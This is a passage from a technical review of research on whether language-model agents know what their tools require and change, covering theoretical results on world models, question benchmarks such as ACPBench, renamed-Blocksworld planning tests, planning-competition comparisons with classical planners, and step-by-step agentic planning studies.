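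Benchmarks report averages, whereas the original theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) partly closes this gap by proving a similar result for agents with low average regret. But the average has to be over goals designed to test every transition, so an average over an arbitrary set of benchmark tasks is not enough.

Nayebi also shows when success requires memory. Suppose *edit* and *approve* both return only "Saved", and a record is ready to send only if the agent edits it before approving it. An agent that remembers only the latest message cannot tell which it did first, so it will make mistakes on tasks that depend on the order. If no task depends on the order, success is no evidence that the agent keeps track of it, which is why Nayebi writes that "necessity is task-relative".

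### Which rules a set of tasks covers

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that no realistic agent is good at everything. It considers deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse. The original theorem assumes competence only up to a fixed depth, so the two results are compatible. An agent may also not need to be competent everywhere. An online purchase can depend on a few steps, such as logging in and submitting the form, while errors about other parts of the site make no difference.

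They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))$$

At a depth of 100 in their experiments, this limited the error to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier theorem. The procedure requires a simulator or reliable data because it compares the agent's choices with the true probability before it certifies a transition. It can audit an agent's knowledge of familiar tools but cannot show how an unfamiliar tool works.

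In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent took a near-optimal route to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

In the record example, we can work out by hand which false beliefs each goal would expose. We assume the agent has exactly one false belief and chooses the shortest plan it expects to work. The run ends if a tool refuses a call, and the agent can declare a goal impossible. The record starts open and approved.

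| False belief | {sent} | {edited, sent} | {edited, approved} | {open, sent}, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *edit* keeps the approval | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| *send* doesn't need approval | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| *send* leaves the record open | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| *edit* works on a closed record | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| *approve* works on a closed record | passes | passes | passes | passes |

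The goal {sent} takes one call and exposes none of these errors. {edited, sent} exposes four, but a failure doesn't show which error caused it. An agent that thinks *edit* keeps the approval and one that thinks *send* doesn't need it will both try *edit, send*. Adding the goal {edited, approved} distinguishes them. An agent that thinks *send* leaves the record open and one that thinks *edit* works on closed records will both try *send, edit*, and only the impossible goal distinguishes them. None of the goals exposes the belief about *approve*, because a record that starts in this state is always approved by the time it closes. Exposing that belief would take a different starting state, such as a closed record without approval.

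These results also depend on ending the run at the first refusal. Otherwise, an agent that tried *edit, send* could recover and pass. The theorem's goals rule out such recoveries by making the agent commit itself at the start. To detect an agent that approves before every *send* out of habit, the experimenter needs a task where an unnecessary approval counts as a failure.

An observer who assumes that the agent is competent can also infer the wrong rules. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. Someone who saw only the plan *edit, send* could reasonably conclude that editing preserves approvals.

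Success on a task set therefore supports the claim that an agent knows a particular rule only if getting that rule wrong would have changed the outcome of at least one task, and if the agent could not have learned the rule from an error message during the run. To support a claim about a whole set of tools, the tasks must meet these conditions for every precondition and effect in question, which will usually require varied starting states and some impossible goals. For tools with random outcomes, Nayebi shows that a single bet on whether something will happen reveals only whether the agent treats it as more or less likely than not, so finding the probability takes a series of bets at different thresholds.

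Even this coverage relies on an assumption that the theorems don't make, namely that the agent treats *edit* as following one rule everywhere, as its PDDL definition does. An experimenter has to assume this because no benchmark can test *edit* in every state. A record that starts open and approved can be in five states, so ten such records have nearly ten million possible combinations. Varying the records and circumstances tested makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

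### Whether the agent can use what it knows

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can state its model or apply it to something new. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning. In the messaging example, the experimenter gets the figure of 0.7 by comparing a series of choices, and the agent may never have calculated it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly points out that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal models leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

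*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can contain a model of its environment that it can't fully use itself. The agents in its experiment learned only how much reward to expect from each action. If an agent has only one goal, these values may not be enough to determine where an action leads. For example, two places in a maze that are equally far from the exit have the same value. Adding goals can remove the ambiguity. The researchers trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then used a separate algorithm to extract the model of movement implied by the learned values. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at making the joints reach a target velocity, although the original agents had practised only positions. The method doesn't apply to agents that learn no such values, and the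 experiments did not include language models.

An agent could therefore pass every task in the table and still be unable to explain that editing cancels an approval. Only direct questions can reveal this gap. Failure is also ambiguous, since an agent may have learned an accurate model and still miss its goals because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues note.

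## Asking models to state preconditions and predict effects

An experimenter can ask a model which tool calls are possible and what each one changes. The model doesn't have to plan how to reach a goal, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from poor planning. Direct questions can also expose errors that don't affect the result of any task in a test set, such as predicting that *approve* works on a closed record. It is still unclear whether a model that answers correctly will also use the tools properly.

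### Questions about calls, states and plans

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning about plans into seven kinds of question, and a later version adds an eighth, choosing the next action. The table applies all eight to the record with three tools. Unless an example says otherwise, the record starts open and approved, and the goal is for it to be edited and sent.

| Question type | Example | Answer |
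|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which calls are possible now? | all three |
| Progression | What does *edit* change? | "edited" becomes true, "approved" false |
| Reachability | After *send*, can the record still become edited? | no |
| Action reachability | After *send*, can *approve* ever run again? | no |
| Validation | Where does *edit, send* fail? | at the second call |
| Justification | Which call in *approve, edit, approve, send* is unnecessary? | the first |
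| Landmarks | If the record starts unapproved, what must become true before it can be sent? | "approved" |
| Next action | Which call brings the goal closer? | *edit* |

The benchmark's questions come from PDDL files for 13 domains, so planning programs can work out the correct answers. Templates turn the files into English, and each question has a yes-or-no version and a four-option version.

The English descriptions don't always state the rules. In one progression question from the later version, a package and a truck are at the same location, and the model must list what becomes true and false when someone loads the package. Under the usual PDDL rules for this domain, the package is now in the truck and no longer at the location, although in everyday English a package in a parked truck is still at that location. The description lists the two kinds of fact, "at" and "in", but not how loading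 changes them. A model can therefore answer incorrectly because it doesn't know the convention, even if it understands what happens when a package is loaded into a truck.

In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 82% on the yes-or-no questions and 75% on the four-option ones, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 97% for applicability and 95% for progression, but only 58% for action reachability, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, averaged 87% on the four-option questions.

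*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer options, because an agent has to come up with its own calls. A program checks the free-form answers and gives no partial credit. On applicability questions, for example, the model must list every possible call and no others. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on progression and 80% on choosing the next action, but no higher than 66% on any other question type.

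In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The first three score columns show averages over the models tested, and the last shows scores for Qwen3.5-27B when it reasoned step by step.

| Question type | Yes or no | Four options | Open-ended | Qwen3.5-27B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
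| Validation | 71% | 49% | 46% | 93% |
| Progression | 85% | 83% | 46% | 76% |
| Reachability | 75% | 72% | 29% | 57% |
| Landmarks | 77% | 77% | 25% | 54% |
| Applicability | 82% | 79% | 16% | 39% |
| Action reachability | 63% | 66% | 3% | 7% |

Much of the steep fall on applicability could come from the scoring. A model that judges single calls correctly 82% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 14% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. An agent needs just one suitable call at each step, so a low score here is less alarming than it looks. The scoring doesn't explain low scores on action reachability, where a model only has to name one call that can never become possible. A model that can't do this may struggle to notice that a task has become impossible.

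Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models from educational testing to the results and found that two separate abilities explained them best. One is working out what a call needs and does, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other is identifying everything that could eventually happen, which barely improved with either. When the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable states, Qwen3.5-27B's reachability score rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. Whenever the program's list was correct, so was the answer. The study didn't test any of the leading closed models, so these scores don't show the limits of models in late 2026. *PetriBench* (2026) tests newer models on related questions, such as which states a system can reach, whether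 it can get stuck, and how few steps something takes.

### Predicting a result and planning to reach one

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tests prediction and planning in the same kind of world, a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt gives the position of every object and the effects of all six actions, so the model has no rules to discover. In the Predict task, the model receives a list of actions and must work out where the agent ends up and which way it faces. In the Plan task, the model must write a list of actions that takes the agent next to a target object. A program checks the plan by running it.

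The latest version of the study covers seven models. The table gives their single-attempt success rates, overall and for longer sequences. For Plan, length is the number of actions in a reference solution.

| Model | Predict, all | Predict, 26 or more actions | Plan, all | Plan, 21–30 actions | Plan, over 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98% | 93% | 75% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 77% | 77% | 48% | 22% |
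| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 74% | 71% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 47% | 32% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 18% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 14% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 5% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The models that predict well also tend to plan well, but every model plans worse than it predicts. The two tasks used different levels, so the gap sizes are only approximate. Malek and colleagues left extended reasoning at its default setting, and more reasoning might let the models manage longer plans.

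Part of the gap comes from Predict questions that can be answered without the map. If the agent never meets a wall or a closed door, the model only has to add up the moves and turns, so the question tests the effects of moving but not its preconditions. Still, the stronger models stayed accurate in levels with several rooms, where the layout matters more. With nine rooms and unlocked doors, Kimi-K2.5 scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87%.

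The written answers of the two Claude models suggest why their plans fail. The models propose a route with a single turn, check it against the list of objects, and shift it by a row or column if something is in the way. This method fails when no route of that shape is clear, even if the model knows exactly what each action does. The plans that succeed are close to the shortest possible at every grid size.

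A third task, Decompose, asks for a list of subgoals, such as "open the red door" and "pick up the ball". When a conventional solver filled in missing subgoals, the models' lists achieved the mission 76–89% of the time. Without that help, they succeeded 36–72% of the time, and no model's list succeeded on a mission needing ten or more subgoals. The models mostly left out steps that make later actions possible, such as opening a door or clearing a blocked path. Some omissions are less serious, since the test also expects a few steps that only the solver's conventions require.

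### Writing out the rules

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, had 18 models write the rules of household actions themselves. The tasks came from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. A model received the starting state, the goal, and the name and parameters of each relevant action, and wrote the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. The researchers compared these with human-written rules by F1. They also gave the model's rules to a planning program and recorded how often it found a plan. In a separate test, each model wrote a sequence of actions to run in the simulator. These are some of the VirtualHome results:

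| Model | F1 of written rules | Planner found a plan | Model's own actions succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 41.8% | 11.8% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Large | 36.1% | 31.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.1% | 91.9% | 76.7% |

The planner succeeded most often with Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules, even though they were among the least accurate. This can happen because a missing precondition makes planning easier. If a model's rules omit the approval that *send* requires, the planner will readily find the plan *edit, send*. Li and colleagues note that such plans may not work in the actual environment. They found that models tended to leave out preconditions about the state of objects and to add unfounded ones about where things are. Models had particular trouble with relations such as holding an object, as when a person must be holding a toothbrush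 before brushing their teeth.

In the published scores, models that wrote better rules also tended to act better. Across all 18 models, the correlation between F1 and success at acting is 0.67 in VirtualHome and 0.85 in BEHAVIOR, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Without the three models that acted worst, it is still 0.81 in BEHAVIOR but drops to 0.14 in VirtualHome. Stronger models are often better at both tasks, which could produce such a correlation even if models didn't use the written rules when acting. The acting test also gave models the transition rules, so a model could pass without being able to write them.

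These are physical actions that most people know well. For their 100 office tools, Babu and Iyer gave models documentation and traces as well as names and schemas. Traces are records of the state before and after a call. Each row of the table adds to the evidence in the row above. The two rows with traces each come from a single model, while the others are averages over several.

| Evidence | F1 for preconditions | F1 for effects | Contracts entirely correct |
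|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| + description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| + schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| + documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| + traces, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |
| + traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 74% |

The traces helped with effects, which is expected because most of them record successful calls, and these reveal little about preconditions. The average score for preconditions was already perfect without traces, so the experiment can't show whether traces would help models find a precondition that the documentation omits. A fixed list of permitted state variables also made the task easier than it would be with real tools, which have no such list.

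Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to filter the tools an agent sees. At each step, the filter shows only the tool that the contracts imply is needed next. On 102 tasks with calendars, email and files, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with contracts written by Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.0% with the true contracts. With all 100 tools visible, they succeeded 77.5% of the time.

These results show that the contracts were good enough for the filter, but they say little about what the agents knew. The filter left about one visible tool at each step, so an agent mainly had to fill in the arguments. The acting models also weren't the model that wrote the contracts. They were two Amazon Nova models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The researchers left Llama 3.3 70B out of the average because it almost always failed, even with the true contracts.)

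Contracts that were accurate on average were not always enough, even for the filter. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter revealed the right next tool at only 84.1% of 283 steps from correct solutions. Adding traces raised this to 100%. The traces came mainly from correct solutions in the same simulated environment, so they probably contained exactly the effects that the tasks needed.

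Writing down a particular problem is easier than writing down the rules. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026) had two open models with about 120 billion parameters turn 2,550 English descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. The models used tool calls to declare objects, starting facts and goals, either one at a time or in batches, and a program rejected any declaration that didn't fit the domain. Qwen 3.5 made errors in 0.24% of problems and GPT-OSS in 0.59%. When they wrote the PDDL problem file as text instead, Qwen 3.5 made errors in 7.06% and GPT-OSS in 5.53%.

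The domain file in this study supplied the preconditions and effects, so the models did not have to know or guess them. A conventional planner then searched for the plan. In the record example, a model would have to state that the record is open and approved and should end up edited and sent. The descriptions also followed templates, so a vague request from a real user would be harder to translate. For tools with reliable written rules, though, an agent can reach a valid plan by translating the request accurately and leaving the rest to a planner.

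### Whether correct answers lead to correct actions

To compare a model's answers with its actions properly, an experimenter has to collect both in the same situation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this for 18 systems in 19,663 states from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. They asked each system what to do next and, separately, asked factual questions such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was holding, or whether the rules allowed an action. Seventeen systems choose from a list of options without writing out any reasoning, while GPT-6.1 reasons first.

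For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A large share is expected when most answers are correct, so it doesn't show that knowing the facts hardly matters. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94% of states, so about 94% of its errors would have fallen there even if facts and actions were unrelated. Error rates are more useful. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 10% of states where it had all the facts right and 30% of states where it had at least one wrong. For JEV, one of the fast systems, the rates were 21% and 38%.

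Correct answers therefore predict correct actions, but far from perfectly. The six systems chose the right action in 62–70% of the states where they got a fact wrong. In 300 coding states, JEV chose the right action every time but answered only 85% of the factual questions correctly.

Some of the actions counted as wrong were among the best available, as the researchers found by exhaustive search in three of the simulators. When GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly but its action was still counted as wrong, that action was optimal 34% of the time in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third.

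A wrong action after correct answers may also mean that the experimenter asked the wrong questions. Let $S$ be a group of states that share the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right next actions in state $s$. The answers are enough to choose an action only if at least one action is right in every state of the group:

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose we ask only whether the record is open and whether it has been edited, and both answers are yes. The next call should be *send* if the record is approved and *approve* if it isn't, so a system can answer both questions correctly and still have no basis for choosing between the calls. If we also ask whether the record is approved, the answers determine the call.

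Li and colleagues built 1,200 states that meet this condition. Each has an ordered list of rules, a history that establishes the relevant facts, and nine possible actions. JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly and always chose correctly when given the facts without the history. Given only the history, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%, so it could extract the facts and apply the rules, but not reliably do both in one step. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time from the history, and in most of its errors it had also misread a fact. For a model that reasons before acting, a wrong action on these states is therefore better evidence that it misunderstood part of the situation.

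In the ordinary states, giving systems the correct answers raised most systems' accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points. In a household simulator, facts chosen specifically for the decision improved JEV's accuracy by 5 points, while stating the next subgoal improved it by 16. JEV's errors often came from failing to identify the next subgoal, which questions about preconditions and effects would not reveal.

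Other studies also find that models' actions match their knowledge more closely when they reason first. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task needed a tool with whether they called one. One Qwen model with 235 billion parameters judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by 43 percentage points. For the version that reasons first, the difference was 2 points. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a smaller gap after reasoning in a grid world, even though the state could then be read less precisely from the agent's internal activity. Editing the written reasoning changed the agent's preferred action much more than editing an internal signal that predicted how decisive the action would be.

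A model can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On progression questions, it was right 88% of the time. But a classifier can extract information that a model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the models would act on that information.

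A more direct way to test the link is to train a model to answer the questions and see whether its plans improve. Kokel and colleagues trained a Granite model with 8 billion parameters on questions from eight of their domains. In five other domains, its average rose from 45% to 81% on yes-or-no questions and from 17% to 71% on four-option ones. Its planning improved much less consistently. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems, its score rose from 24 to 44 on 600 problems about stacking blocks, but only from 14 to 15 on 285 about deliveries.

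Correct answers about a rule are also a weak guide to what a model will do when the rule changes. Li and colleagues edited the stated policies in some states so that the usual action was no longer right. The systems read the new policies correctly but acted on them in only 22–72% of cases. An agent might answer correctly that *edit* now cancels approvals and still call *send* straight afterwards.

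## Planning when the rules are stated

When the prompt states every precondition and effect, ignorance of the tools can't explain a failed plan. In 2023, the best language model solved about a third of small block-stacking puzzles with prompts like this. By 2026, one model had outperformed the winners of a planning competition on much harder problems, but other models from the same year made mistakes in most of their plans for cooking a meal.

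### Blocksworld and its renamed versions

Much of the early evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this puzzle and a delivery problem called Logistics into about 26,000 English prompts, each beginning with the rules. The tasks include writing a plan, checking one, predicting its result and repairing it after an unexpected change.

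In one example, the red block was on the blue one, the yellow block was on the orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then moved the red block to the table, and then put orange on red. The plan is valid, but moving the red block was unnecessary because nothing was on top of it.

Stating the rules doesn't stop a model from using what it already knows about blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but uses misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. Drew McDermott had introduced such renamed problems at the 1998 planning competition to check that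 the competing programs didn't rely on knowledge of particular puzzles. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner, which only matches symbols.

The table shows the share of 600 problems that each of three models solved without a worked example in the prompt. Each problem has three to five blocks.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
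| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

GPT-4 produced 210 correct plans with the original names, one when the names were misleading, and none when they were random. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning (which should be robust to name change)". Renaming doesn't change the transition function, so a system that works from the stated rules should do equally well under any names. GPT-4 didn't, so it must have relied on associations with the familiar words.

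When given VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 corrected 41 of 50 failed plans in ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in the Mystery version. When the researchers changed only the example plan in the prompt, an older model, Instruct-GPT3, failed some problems it had previously solved. The researchers also distinguished knowing which actions exist and what they do from putting those actions in an order that works. In their view, language models are good at the former because of their broad knowledge but bad at ordering actions, and many reported successes at planning weddings or meals hardly test ordering.

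One premise of the argument is too strong, because people also reason less well with misleading names. A drop in the score is therefore compatible with some real reasoning. The researchers gave the puzzle to 50 people, and 39 found a valid plan, but everyone was given the version with ordinary names, so there is no human score on the Mystery problems for comparison. The argument is still convincing for GPT-4, because it solved only 9% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt included an example that tracked the state after every action.

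It is much less convincing for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems without a worked example. Earlier models had stayed below 5% when the prompt contained no example or only a plain one. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the 2023 study, contrasted the "approximate retrieval" of older models with o1's "approximate reasoning". With random names, o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%, but the names may not explain the whole drop, because those problems were in PDDL and the others were in English.

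o1-preview still failed most larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps each. It recognised only 27% of 100 impossible problems with ordinary names and 16% with random names, and usually wrote a full plan for the rest. With random names, it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the small problems in about a tenth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average with ordinary names.

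How much renaming hurts a model's planning depends on which names change and what replaces them. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the predicates of Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when every predicate had a new one. The model never declined to answer, but it proposed more malformed and impossible moves. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), a second model learned to choose names that would confuse the planner, and these lowered success far more than random names did. A model that scores well on one renamed version may therefore score poorly on another.

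Reasoning models can partly make up for unhelpful names by reasoning for longer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each Mystery Blocksworld problem it solved, substantially more than for ordinary Blocksworld problems. An agent that has to act quickly or cheaply may not be able to generate that many tokens for a plan.

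### Problems from a planning competition

The largest recent test is the study by Corrêa and colleagues, revised in May 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the tasks in training. The tasks are far larger than those in PlanBench. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of over 1,000 steps, whereas those in PlanBench need at most 16 steps.

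Besides the PDDL files, each prompt contained two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The model had no tools and had to write the whole plan, which VAL then checked. The comparison programs included the standard planner LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, against 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. GPT-5 solved 205, while the older GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero.

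Each score in the table is out of 45. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the domain in its written reasoning after the names were removed.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary → random names | GPT-5, ordinary → random names | Scorpion Maidu | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 29 | yes |
| Floortile | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 21 | yes |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 22 | yes |
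| Transport | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 33 | yes |
| Childsnack | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 23 | no |
| Miconic | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 45 | no |
| Rovers | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 31 | no |
| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 30 | no |

Gemini's lead over the planners depends on the mix of domains. It did much better than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, and much worse in Rovers and Miconic. A competition with more domains like Rovers would have put the planner ahead. The increase in Transport from 30 to 34 when the names were less helpful also suggests that a difference of a few tasks can be due to chance, so the difference between 245 and 234 is better read as a tie.

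The identification check tests whether a model recognizes a familiar puzzle despite the random names. For example, a model can infer from rules about pushing boxes around a grid that the puzzle is Sokoban, then use strategies it learned in training. Gemini often identified the puzzle in its reasoning in four domains and never did in the other four.

If Gemini's success depended on recognising the puzzle, it should have lost most in the domains it didn't identify. It lost 7 of 141 tasks there and 7 of 104 in the domains it did identify. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recall alone can't explain its ability. GPT-5, whose reasoning was not available, lost 30 of 73 tasks in the four domains Gemini identified and 23 of 132 in the others. This could mean familiar names helped GPT-5 most with the puzzles that training data covers best, although the two groups of domains differ in other ways.

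The check can't prove that a problem was new to the model, because a model can use a familiar pattern without naming it in its reasoning. All eight domains were also public before the study, though the individual tasks were new. And a simple routine can produce a very long plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. Following this routine correctly for hundreds of steps requires accurate tracking of the state, but not much search.

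Gemini 3.1 Pro can work from written rules even when the names carry no meaning, which is important for agents with documented tools. However, it used substantially more reasoning on the tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The models also needed clusters of specialised chips, while the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds. Gemini was the newest model in the study, but stronger models have appeared since, so its scores probably understate what was possible by late 2026.

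### Acting one call at a time

In these tests, the model writes a complete plan before any step is carried out. An agent that sees the result of each call should have an easier task, because it doesn't have to predict the state many steps ahead. But its success is weaker evidence that it knows what its tools require and change, because the simulator can supply information the model would otherwise have to work out.

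*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) connects Blocksworld to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Each of the four moves is a tool whose description gives its preconditions and effects. Other tools return the rules, report the current state, or check whether a complete plan would run. If a plan breaks a rule, the checking tool returns the first faulty step and an explanation. The researchers told OpenAI's o3 to make a plan, have it checked, correct it if necessary and only then carry it out. They ran 50 scenarios once each, ten of each of five kinds.

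| Kind of scenario | Success | Average planning attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move puts a block in its final place | 80% | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Some blocks must first move out of the way | 70% | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible | 100% | 1.8 | $0.08 |
| Larger blocks can't go on smaller ones | 70% | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack are visible | 60% | 3.1 | $0.63 |

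Each row has ten scenarios, so a difference of ten percentage points is one scenario. The perfect score on impossible scenarios is also less impressive than it looks, because o3 sometimes said that solvable scenarios were impossible.

Even though o3 could have its plans checked, it failed some scenarios. The checker confirms only that a plan can run, not that it reaches the goal, and o3 sometimes stopped too early or broke a rule while carrying a plan out. The table in this version also has room for only a few stacks, so an agent can't spread all the blocks out. Because o3 never attempted the scenarios without the tools, the results don't show how much the tools helped.

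Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They wrote PyPDDLEngine, a simulator that lets an agent take one action at a time in any simple PDDL problem. The agent can also request the current state and the possible actions, have a complete plan checked, and return to the start at any time. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions, with three minutes for each. In the direct condition, the model wrote complete plans until one passed validation or time ran out, without being told what was wrong with the failed plans.

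The model solved 68 of 102 problems (66.7%) when it worked step by step and 65 (63.7%) when it wrote complete plans. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved 87. Each method ran once per problem, so the three-problem difference between the model's two methods could easily be chance. Working step by step used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as writing complete plans. In six cases the step-by-step agent stopped because it classified the problem as impossible, but the model solved four of those problems when it wrote complete plans.

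Göbel and colleagues think the feedback helped so little because it does not measure progress. After each action, the agent learns that the action worked and what the state is now, but not whether it is any closer to the goal. A failing software test, by contrast, shows a programmer something that still needs fixing. The comparison also favored the direct method, because it could try again until a validator accepted its plan. On the problems it solved, the direct method typically needed two attempts.

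They also noticed that when the model succeeded, its plans were usually shorter than those of a version of Fast Downward designed to keep improving its solutions, and that feedback didn't make them shorter. They suggest that the model was recalling good solutions to a famous puzzle. A run with random names could have tested this, but the study doesn't include one. The study is also weak evidence of whether the model knew the preconditions of each move, because the simulator would list the possible moves on request.

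Acting step by step can even do harm if mistakes are final. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), a run ended as soon as the agent attempted an impossible action. The 50 tasks come from three standard domains and two new ones, assigning traffic to servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. The rules are in ordinary English. In the hospital domain, discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, and a plan has to allow for that.

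The best model, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan after some reasoning, but only 40.0% when it acted through tools. All four models did worse with tools. The environment can't explain the drop, because an agent could have fetched the whole description with four calls, written a complete plan and then carried it out. Every successful plan from the written-plan condition would have fitted within the call limit.

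The agents took one action after another without a complete plan and checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt included a warning that an impossible action would end the run. Unmet preconditions caused 84% of the failures. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action, made almost no difference, probably because the critic had only the same history and couldn't check the state.

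All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers chose ones without built-in reasoning, so newer agents may behave better. Still, the contrast with PyPDDLEngine is informative. There, an agent could recover from any mistake by starting again, and acting step by step cost it nothing in success. An agent that can't undo its mistakes needs to know before it acts whether the preconditions hold, either by working it out or by checking. (Both studies involve different models and tasks, so the rule about mistakes is not the only possible cause of the difference.)

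### Silent effects in the kitchen

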